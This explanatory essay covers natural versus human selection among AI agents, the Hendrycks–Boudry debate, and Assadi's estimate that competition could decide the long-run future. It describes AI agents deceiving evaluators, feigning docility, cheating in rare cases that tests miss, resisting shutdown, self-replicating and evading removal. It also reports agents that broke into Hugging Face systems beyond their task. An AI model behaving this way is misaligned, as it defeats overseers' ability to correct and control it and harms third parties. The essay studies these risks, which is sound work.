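# How Long-Run Selection Among Future Agents Should Shape AI Strategy Today

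## What selection among future agents means for decisions made now

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more copies or more resources become more common. It doesn't require genes, and a few researchers in biology, philosophy and computer science have asked whether it will also act on AI agents. These are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can run code, send messages or spend money along the way. People can quickly copy an agent, alter the copy and put it to work, and some future agents may do the copying themselves. If many different agents compete for the same machines and customers, the traits that spread fastest may come to dominate, whether or not anyone wanted them.

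Selection among future agents could go badly even if nobody builds a malicious system. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads to an outcome that "almost no one would have chosen". People may or may not be worse off in such a future. The paper calls the harmful outcome "value erosion", a lasting loss of what people care about, caused by competitive pressure.

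### The three conditions for selection

According to the usual summary, from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, selection operates when members of a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes Lewontin's 1970 wording in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* before offering his own reformulations.

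Software easily meets the condition of variation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many agents rather than one, because individuals, companies and armies will each adapt a general model to their own ends. In his illustrative story, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Two such agents could share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, and differ by a single line in the prompt.

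The inheritance condition is also easy to meet, at least in a loose sense. Weights can be copied exactly, and prompts, stored memories and operating rules pass from one version to the next, forming a lineage. Hendrycks requires only that each generation resemble the one before, so he also counts imitation and the reuse of old training data and designs in a model trained from scratch. Lewontin's wording is stricter because it requires that the tendency to do well itself be inherited. For example, when a product wins its market by arriving first, its successor inherits the code but not the head start.

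*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, of which five were fine-tunes, trained further on new data, and thirteen were quantizations, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so reproduction in this family was very unequal.

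Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than a parent and its child did, which would be unusual in organisms that reproduce asexually. They infer that models change quickly and in the same direction, for instance towards English-only support and shorter documentation. The evidence for descent is good, but there is little evidence about which behaviours are passed down, because the study compared the labels and documents attached to each model rather than weights or behaviour.

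The remaining condition, unequal reproduction, follows from scarcity. A copy does nothing unless it runs, and running it takes processors, electricity and somebody willing to pay. Agents that bring in more money can pay for more computing power, and buyers drop the agents they like less. Hendrycks compares this with the history of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, Chrome spread, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement browser on Chrome's underlying technology. Microsoft's new browser therefore inherited traits from Chrome, even though browsers don't reproduce. Hendrycks adds that a product can also spread by merely appearing useful.

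As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out, the fact that variants reproduce at different rates does not establish that their differences caused the result. One type can become more common by chance alone, which biologists call drift. A popular model may have an odd phrase that now appears in thousands of products, even though the phrase did not attract any customers. Calling a trait selected requires showing that it helped the variant reproduce.

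### A worked example

Suppose two groups of agents start with equal resources. Call them the reinvestors and the spenders. Both earn a return of 10% a year. The reinvestors put all of it back into growth. The spenders use a tenth of each year's gain on something they value for its own sake, whether art, the care of humans or a slower and more honest way of doing business, and so they grow at 9%. After *t* years the spenders' share of all resources is

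1.09^*t* / (1.09^*t* + 1.10^*t*)

which comes to about 29% after 100 years, 10% after 240 and 1% after 500. The percentage point of growth that the spenders forgo each year is the competitive cost of their value.

The spenders still grow very rich in absolute terms. After a century they own about 5,500 times what they began with, and each year they spend more than fifty times their original fortune on the thing they care about. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can lose to another. It may run out of resources and die, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily declines. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because the faster growers take up space and matter that could have served better purposes, and he questions whether the smaller party could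 protect its property in the long run. Someone who cares only about the spenders' absolute wealth can disregard the lost opportunity but still has reason to worry about whether they can keep their property.

The arithmetic assumes that growth rates stay constant for five centuries, an assumption no real economy meets. By then the spenders alone would own about five quintillion times their original stake. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially over time, whereas compound growth is exponential. Growth rates must therefore fall eventually, and the two groups will then either keep their existing shares or fight over a nearly fixed stock of resources.

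The groups in the example also never trade, so the reinvestors cannot pay for anything the spenders do better. No authority taxes reinvestment, subsidises spending or stops one group from robbing the other. Neither group changes strategy, whereas real spenders who saw their share shrinking might save for a century and spend afterwards, and real reinvestors might eventually question the point of more growth and start spending. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the result in either direction. Theft would speed up the spenders' decline if they were the weaker side, while a modest tax on reinvestment could stop it.

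The year is also an arbitrary unit. If the same gap opened every week, 500 rounds would take less than ten years. Hendrycks emphasises this point and imagines several generations of AI systems passing in minutes. But the shares in the example are shares of resources, and winning customers and building data centres takes much longer than copying a file.

The reinvestors' starting share matters as well as their growth rate. If they begin with one millionth of the total, they need about 1,500 years to reach half at the same rates. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a general version of this in a mathematical model. When agents inherit fixed behaviour and a population adapts only because better-suited lineages outgrow the others, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare.

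Their model also gives a way to price a mistake. In each generation one of two actions pays off, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. Let *p* be the probability that a particular action pays off and *f* the fraction of a lineage that chooses it. The lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. Any other split costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

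If an even split is best, a lineage that divides 57 to 43 loses roughly as much each year as the spenders do. A slightly wrong habit can therefore handicap a lineage as much as its ideals can.

Learning speeds up adaptation. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population whose members improve during their lives and pass on the improvement no longer has to wait for a rare lineage to take over. Adaptation is faster still if the agents also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough. Software is well suited to both. A notice from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, about a paper on evolvable AI says that such systems, unlike organisms, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Lo and Zhao's results are theorems about a stylised population and don't predict when any of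 this would happen, but they do mean that the slow pace of selection alone is a poor reason to expect AI populations to change slowly.

### Why a slow process could bear on present choices

The case for attending to selection now depends on lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Without lock-in, selection that takes a century to reduce a group's share of the world's resources from half to 29% might seem like something to leave to later generations.

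The spenders start with half of all resources and can insist on a rule, such as a tax that cancels the reinvestors' advantage. If power follows resources, they can still bargain when their share falls to 29%, but probably not when it falls to 1%. The rule they want stays the same, but they lose the means to get it as their share shrinks.

Competition may also change what the competitors want. Assadi points out that somebody may later gain the power to halt the competition and choose a direction, but competition will by then have shaped the values guiding that choice. Halting it late might therefore preserve very little of what people today would want to save.

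Early decisions can also last a long time. Assadi cites constitutions and the world religions as products of particular decisions that have lasted even though they were not obviously the most competitive options. He quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that America's institutions would take thousands of years to wear out and that it was vital to begin them right. Two and a half centuries is too short to test that claim. Advanced AI might make founding decisions last much longer, because AI systems need not age or die, error correction could preserve a detailed record of values, and operators could reset a system whose goals had shifted. If such systems made the important decisions and enforced the laws, the people who set their goals might determine how society is run for a very long time.

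All of this is only a possibility. Assadi himself observes that rapid technological change has recently kept any one set of practices from becoming dominant, because which practices are advantageous keeps changing. A rule adopted this decade may wash out, meaning that its effects fade until it makes no difference to the expected value of the far future. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) shows that even researchers who agree that uncontrolled selection among AI systems would be dangerous disagree about how near it is.

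### The responses, and the order of the decision

Proposals for dealing with selection differ mainly over who should hold power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, or a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

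Pluralism here means a world in which many actors with different values keep real power. A singleton can contain a great variety of people and projects, but it isn't pluralist if they all exist by permission of the agency at the top. Lock-in can happen under either arrangement. A dictatorship might never end, and rivals might divide the world under a treaty that none of them could later break.

Six responses are on the table:

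1. Early coordination: states and AI developers agree on rules before populations of AI agents begin to compete in earnest.
2. A single world authority: a singleton forbids or taxes what competition would otherwise reward, which Bostrom argued in 2004 only a singleton could do reliably.
3. Limits on copying: humans keep control over which agents reproduce and in what numbers, as the HUN-REN Centre's notice recommends.
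4. Making good values competitive: laws, taxes and subsidies change what pays, so that agents with good values hold their ground.
5. Fixing values in advance: people decide which values AI systems should have and build the systems so that later copies cannot depart from them.
6. Keeping many values in play: no single set of values gains final control, and later generations can still correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

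Several of these depend on one another. A limit on copying needs somebody to enforce it everywhere, which requires coordination or a world authority. Fixing values in advance conflicts with preserving a variety of them, although a society could fix a few rules and leave the rest open.

Choosing among the six responses comes fairly late in the decision. A strategist first has to ask whether selection would operate on AI systems at all, and under whose control, since a population that humans breed for their own purposes calls for different measures from one that reproduces in the open. If selection would operate, the strategist then has to judge whether competition is likely to decide the future, and whether anyone can forecast that well enough to act on it. Doubt about either weakens the case for demanding measures, though it may leave room for less demanding ones. The next question is which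 rules would have to be in place before the competition starts and which could wait until people know more. The strategist can then compare the responses and what each would require. How much effort to put in is the last decision, because money and attention spent on selection are unavailable for other dangers, some of which may arrive sooner.

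## Checking whether AI systems are under natural selection or human selection

Lewontin's three conditions hold for both wolves, which evolved under natural selection, and spaniels, which people bred. So a strategist who has established that AI systems meet the conditions still doesn't know which of the two those systems will resemble. That depends on who or what determines which systems multiply, and since 2023 a handful of biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over how much of that people control.

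### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

One of Hendrycks's two premises is that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. In his scenario, companies and armies give work to AI agents because agents cost less than staff and work faster. At first people check the results carefully. After months without a correction, the checks start to look like a waste of money, and an organisation that keeps paying for them falls behind one that doesn't. The instructions also get vaguer. A company whose agent has produced good advertising from detailed briefs may just ask it for another campaign, and give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. People give up control without ever deciding to, and once AI systems also develop their own successors, people have little say in what the next generation is like.

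The other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother then mates again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, an AI agent whose owner tells it only not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent plus some illegal ones, so it will generally do better even if it rarely uses the illegal ones. Hendrycks expects deception and self-preservation to give agents a similar advantage. For example, an agent that has made itself essential to a power grid is hard to switch off.

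Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because even if some developers succeed in building altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that replace them. His premises also strengthen each other, since selfish agents will take more control from humans, which will make selection stronger. He admits that evolution sometimes produces altruism, among relatives or between partners who can return a favour. But he doubts that this will protect humans, because advanced AI systems may not need anything humans can offer. He also grants that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition.

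### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they object that Hendrycks begins with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding by humans, and then draws conclusions that hold only without human selection. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between selection with and without human choice in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but it matters a great deal for predicting traits. Dog breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient as a result.

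Their argument draws on Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, rather than sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. The dimensions include how accurately reproduction preserves a trait, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations that score high on all of them are "paradigmatic" cases. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves without mutating.

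Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to fall well short of a paradigm case of natural selection. Developers borrow from rival products, so traits cross between lineages. They also replace whole designs at once, whereas organisms usually change in small steps. Above all, engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose which versions survive. Choosing the survivors matters more than designing the variants, because a population will become tamer over time if people keep only its tame members, even when the variants arise at random.

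A little arithmetic shows how breeding can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose that agents which cheat customers earn 10% more than honest ones, and that their owners therefore copy them 10% more often. Suppose also that in each generation developers catch a fraction *c* of the cheating agents and delete them. For every copy that an honest agent leaves, a cheating one then leaves on average

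1.1 × (1 − *c*)

copies, which is more than one only if *c* is below about 9%. Developers who catch one cheat in ten already make honesty the winning trait, though only just.

Biologists most often count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test because most choose their own mates. A domesticated population need not be gentle. Boudry and Friederich point out that if an army selected AI systems for lethality, those systems would still be fully domesticated.

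No one directs selection in a market the way a breeder does, and Hendrycks expects competition between firms to weaken whatever preference for safety each of them has. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Regulators imposed standards, and travellers cared about safety records. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison holds where a product's failures hurt its customers. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe aircraft, but a company may profit when its AI agent breaks the law unnoticed and the harm falls on others.

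Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild, in which people keep the plants or animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. A firm that keeps whichever agent earns the most selects in much the same way. Humans make every choice, but nobody chooses the trait that spreads. So human selection can favour docility, but only if buyers, regulators or courts penalise agents that lack it. Boudry and Friederich attach much the same condition to their conclusion.

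An agent that understood how developers were judging it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an agent that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to grow over many generations while developers failed to breed it out. Boudry and Friederich would not blame natural selection if a selfish deceiver arose in some other way, though they concede that this would be small consolation after a catastrophe.

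### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define "evolvable AI" as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

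In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a commentary for the journal, Boudry reviews the examples given by Müller and colleagues. Tierra is a digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such systems have produced parasites and arms races, but only in closed environments. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think that such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents leave descendants.

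Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. Breeders chose animals for the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, neither of which helps an animal escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player and no harder to control. That example proves little, because a chess program can act only on a board. Boudry and Friederich themselves observed that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand these things.

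An AI system could harm people without being smarter than they are. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was nearing a "Wuhan moment". In the PNAS commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argued that they had overstated how close uncontrolled AI evolution was. Boudry pointed out that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have always been under human control.

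Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that even breeding could go wrong. Evaluators can judge only a complex AI system's "phenotype", its outward behaviour, and their tests may never trigger a rare but catastrophic failure. Suppose that an agent in the earlier example cheats only in a situation that is common in real business but comes up once in a million test runs. A developer who does 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If nobody notices the cheating later, each cheating agent leaves about 1.09 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves, so the cheating agents spread.

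Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He grants that the practice carries risks, but in the earlier essay he also argued that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. Retraining is a good answer to faults that show up often and do limited harm, but it doesn't help with a fault that does its damage the first time it appears, which is the kind Müller and colleagues had in mind.

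The remaining disagreements are about the precautionary principle and how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite two preprints, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that current systems can copy themselves without explicit prompting and can exploit weaknesses in a host computer to do so without permission. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments concern one requirement for a feral population, the ability to reproduce. The copies would also have to keep finding machines to run on, differ from one another and pass on their differences.

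Boudry also argues that the danger is distant because AI systems don't want anything for themselves. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues similarly that natural selection gave organisms a drive to maintain themselves, while language models take their goals from users' prompts. If that is right, selection would have to create such drives from scratch. Boudry thinks this would take thousands or even millions of generations, but software might go through that many quickly. And selfishness in Hendrycks's sense doesn't require wanting anything; as Boudry himself notes, a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone.

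Both sides accept that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but answers that feral AI systems would face competition from domesticated ones, so his optimism depends on those systems remaining so.

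### Four questions to ask about a population of AI systems

A strategist can learn more about whether an AI system is under natural or human selection by asking four specific questions than by asking whether it is "domesticated." Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) report in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and they consider the usual emphasis on human control too narrow.

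1. Who decides what to copy? In a breeder scenario people approve new systems and decide how many to run. In an ecosystem scenario agents find computing power and start the copies themselves.
2. What passes from one version to the next? It may be weights and code, or it may be memories, files and messages, which are often harder to trace.
3. What earns a system more copies? Good test results, sales and user engagement favour different traits. The most worrying answer is skill at avoiding removal.
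4. Can people stop a line? They would have to notice the problem, find every copy and switch it off.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to the PNAS paper, proposes a similar assessment for regulators. The assessment would also cover what an agent can reach, for instance through browsers, cloud services or robots. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Without these records, an outsider can hardly tell what a system has inherited.

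When a company sells access to a model on its own servers, its staff decide which version to release, and customers decide how much to use it. The next version inherits training data and design ideas, some of them from rivals. Test scores, sales and the law determine which versions continue, and the company can withdraw a model by switching it off. This is a breeder scenario, although selection by sales may favor traits nobody asked for.

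If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive skill. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, done by many people with different tastes. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops without a central plan, and he thinks such variety makes one selfish type less likely to win everywhere. He is right that a person still chooses each copy. But the answer to the fourth question is already no, because nobody can reliably stop a line whose copies sit on thousands of private machines.

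A company can also lose control without any agent escaping. If AI systems choose the design and goals of their successors and staff approve whatever they propose, humans are no longer doing the selecting in any meaningful sense. Boudry and Friederich observe that such selection would not be blind, because the systems would plan it. That makes animal-like selfishness less likely to evolve, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems will choose what people want.

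The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, the website whose model families Laufer and colleagues traced, is mixed evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the site's systems. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), drawing on the published investigations, reports that the agents had set up a shared message board where they exchanged discoveries and coordinated their work. About ten hours later, a new agent found the board, accepted the founding agent's mistaken account of how the test would be scored, and went on to organise hundreds of others. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it, while another judged it unethical and refused.

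Chassang finds nothing in the reports to suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. He thinks ideas spread between them instead, as "memes", Richard Dawkins's term for pieces of culture that people copy from one another. On the first question, OpenAI had started the test that the agents were running in, but the agents decided which ideas to pass on. They passed these on as text, including an error. Ideas gained followers when they seemed to work or when an agent argued for them persuasively. As for stopping the line, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

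Chassang thinks there is a strong case for evolution among these ideas, but the reports he quotes show variation and inheritance more clearly than selection. The mistaken account of the scoring may have spread because it came from the agent that founded the board. Showing that the account had an advantage would require comparing it with rival accounts that failed to spread. The episode was also short, so it provides little evidence about what would happen over many generations.

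Boudry and Friederich treat the sharing of traits across lineages as a reason to regard AI development as less Darwinian. Chassang complicates this point by comparing such sharing to the exchange of plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, sometimes across species. An idea that spreads this way can outlive the agent that first had it, so he recommends that people who contain a rogue agent also find the files it made or used and put them out of reach of other agents.

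## Estimating whether competition will decide the future

People can control which AI systems multiply and still have little influence over the long-run future, because they compete with one another. Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely this competition, rather than anyone's decision, is to determine that future. He names three conditions that could each prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and strong defensive advantage, which makes resources much easier to hold than to seize. If none of them holds, he finds it hard to see what else would prevent it.

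His term "evolutionary future" is narrower than it sounds. A future in which firms compete for customers still counts as chosen if somebody set up the competition for a purpose. So does a compromise that fully satisfies nobody, if the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand. The test is what those actors would have wanted before the competition began, because whoever emerges from it will probably approve of the result.

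### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The popular science writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to make a decision for the whole world.

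In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that nobody recorded what the hunter-gatherers wanted. He calls the account plausible and thinks that is enough to make the possibility worth studying. The case shows that competition can change how almost the whole species lives, but not how often this happens. The farming world also did not last, since industry transformed it.

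### Why the present may mislead

Modern countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many of them restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He gives two reasons not to conclude that competition no longer matters.

People now live far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, so they can act on preferences that would have ruined a poor community. The economist Robin Hanson calls this period a "dreamtime". Income per head must stop rising if there is a limit to the wealth that anyone can extract from fixed resources, and population may then catch up. Humans might prevent this by having few children, and Hear This Idea mentions research disputing the claim that high-fertility groups must eventually take over. But digital minds are so easy to copy that their numbers could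 rise as far as resources allow without broad agreement that they should.

The other reason is that technological change is rapid and keeps altering which practices are most competitive. If progress slows, the most competitive ones could spread everywhere and stay.

Both arguments depend on technological progress eventually slowing down, so they have little bearing on the coming decades. Someone who expects centuries of rapid change can accept both arguments and still expect competition to remain loose for a long time.

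### How the lower bound works

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. Let *G* stand for a world government, *C* for strong coordination without one, and *D* for strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C* | no *G*) × P(no *D* | no *G* and no *C*)

where the vertical bar means "given". Purely for illustration, suppose that there is a 60% chance that no world government lasts, a 60% chance that strong coordination is then missing too, and a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage either. The product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18%.

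The later probabilities have to be conditional because the barriers are connected. A world may fail to form a government because its powers distrust one another, and that distrust would also make a treaty less likely. Multiplying three separate guesses would ignore this connection and could give too low a figure.

The 18% is a lower bound because it counts only the worlds in which every barrier is missing. Competition could also decide the future in some of the other 82%. A world government might govern badly, or last a million years and then break up, with most of the Earth's habitable future still to come. If competition decided the future in a quarter of that 82%, the total would be 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82, or about 39%.

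Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers in his paper, but on Hear This Idea he puts his own lower bound at about 10%. He adds that the multiplication should count only irreversible outcomes. The formula also assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. If there were a 20% chance that one of them did, the illustrative 18% would fall to about 14%.

Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs. The sceptic needs a little less confidence than that. Someone who gives each of the three barriers an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it have failed, holds no extreme opinion but gets a lower bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, on the probability of an evolutionary future. To conclude that such a future is unlikely, the sceptic must also believe that the barriers, once in place, would work and would last.

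### Coordination without a world government

Competition among states or companies is often a collective action problem, in which whoever acts gets the benefit while everyone shares the harm. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that only a state could solve such problems, by managing the shared resource or enforcing property rights in it. Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, found many communities that solved them without a state. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day. If someone fished in the wrong spot, the person whose turn it was would confront them.

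States have coordinated too, for instance to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. These are fairly easy cases, though, because the fishers could see one another's boats, and giving up one class of chemicals did not threaten any state's security.

For harder ones, Assadi turns to the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight. War is so destructive that both sides should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly the settlement that fighting would produce. Private information can prevent such a deal. The United States would like its rivals to know that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack, but an inspector who confirmed this might also learn where to aim. Better verification would reveal only the fact needed for the deal, as a sniffer dog can detect a bomb without anyone opening the bag. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge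 proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else, might one day do this for weapons. Reliable lie detectors would also help, if they could be built.

Fearon's other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two states agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed territory. Gaining the territory makes that state stronger, and it may later try to take the rest. One remedy is for both states to deposit money with a neutral party, which will confiscate the deposit of whichever state breaks the agreement. Hear This Idea cites a partial precedent. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran set up a joint body that settled most of the claims between them out of frozen Iranian assets. But the money was already frozen, so the case doesn't show that rival states would hand over large sums voluntarily. A deposit also deters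 a state only if breaking the agreement is worth less to it than the deposit, and permanent dominance would be worth more than almost any sum.

States might instead jointly build machines that enforce a treaty automatically, but each would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested how hard such sabotage is to spot. Entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The code had to look honest to expert readers while accepting fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the test analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. A state using such a program could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Formally verifiable programming languages, which allow proofs about what a program does, might have blocked the trick, though the parties could still misunderstand what a proof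 had established.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve these problems by reading one another's code and rewriting their own to make their promises binding. Assadi is not convinced, because if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to understand as human brains are for humans.

Coordination would also be easier if the parties had more similar goals. Many political disputes are partly about facts, such as what a tax does to employment, and better evidence could narrow them. Moral views might converge too, if there are moral facts to discover or if careful reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. Assadi doubts that either will happen.

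Greater wealth may discourage fighting even if values stay different, because the rich have more to lose. Suppose a fight would double a person's wealth with a probability of 60% and otherwise kill him. His wellbeing is the natural logarithm of the ratio of his wealth to $500, and death counts as zero. With $1,000, his wellbeing is 0.69 and his expected wellbeing from fighting is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83, so he fights. With $1 billion, his wellbeing is 14.5 and his expected wellbeing from fighting is only 9.1, so he does not fight.

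That result depends on each extra dollar mattering less than the last. An agent that valued every dollar equally would accept the bet at any level of wealth, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. Assadi points out that the diminishing value of money is a feature of present-day human psychology and could change. Some agents might be impossible to bargain with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume, and perhaps to build weapons as an end in itself. Other parties could not talk locusts out of an arms race, because locusts would not see the race as a drawback.

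### When defence is cheap

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a group that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. Hunter-gatherers survived on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean because farmers had no ships that could reach them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to conquer.

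Neither kind of protection is permanent. Better ships eventually reached the Andamans, and a reliable shield against shells and missiles would leave North Korea open to attack. A weapon that favours attack could remove the protection after people had come to rely on it. Some forms of protection are also dangerous. A small state with a weapon that could destroy the world would be safe from conquest, but Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, pointed out to Assadi that it is odd to call such a weapon defensive.

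Space might favour defenders, because they could see an attacker coming from far away. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. But a small, fast projectile could arrive from any direction and do enormous damage to a planet. If the victims could not tell who had fired it, a threat to retaliate would deter nobody. Assadi has no firm view on which side has the advantage. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him.

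Even perfect defence protects only what a group already holds. Hear This Idea considers a rule under which whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever and nobody uses violence. Under this rule, most of space could still go to those who cared most about grabbing it. Groups with other aims might keep up if they were patient enough to grab territory first and enjoy it later. Defence against outsiders would also not prevent competition inside a group's own borders.

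### Whether the three conditions cover everything

The lower bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three barriers are missing. If it were only 70% likely in that case, the illustrative 18% would fall to about 13%.

One reason to doubt the assumption is that competition might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. Under the paper's definition, that future would not be evolutionary. In Hear This Idea, however, Assadi says he mainly cares whether anyone had the chance to choose. The assumption is much safer on that reading, but the figure then measures a loss of control and might include futures people would have welcomed.

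"World government" is also too narrow a label, since a single AI system or company might hold the same power. Reading the first condition as Bostrom's singleton would cover those cases too.

Assadi has since described what might be a fourth barrier. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes giving property rights to advanced AI systems with stable goals. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take everything Alaskans own, worth roughly a trillion dollars, but Assadi says they don't because everyone would then fear being next. He thinks AI systems with property rights would spare human property for the same reason.

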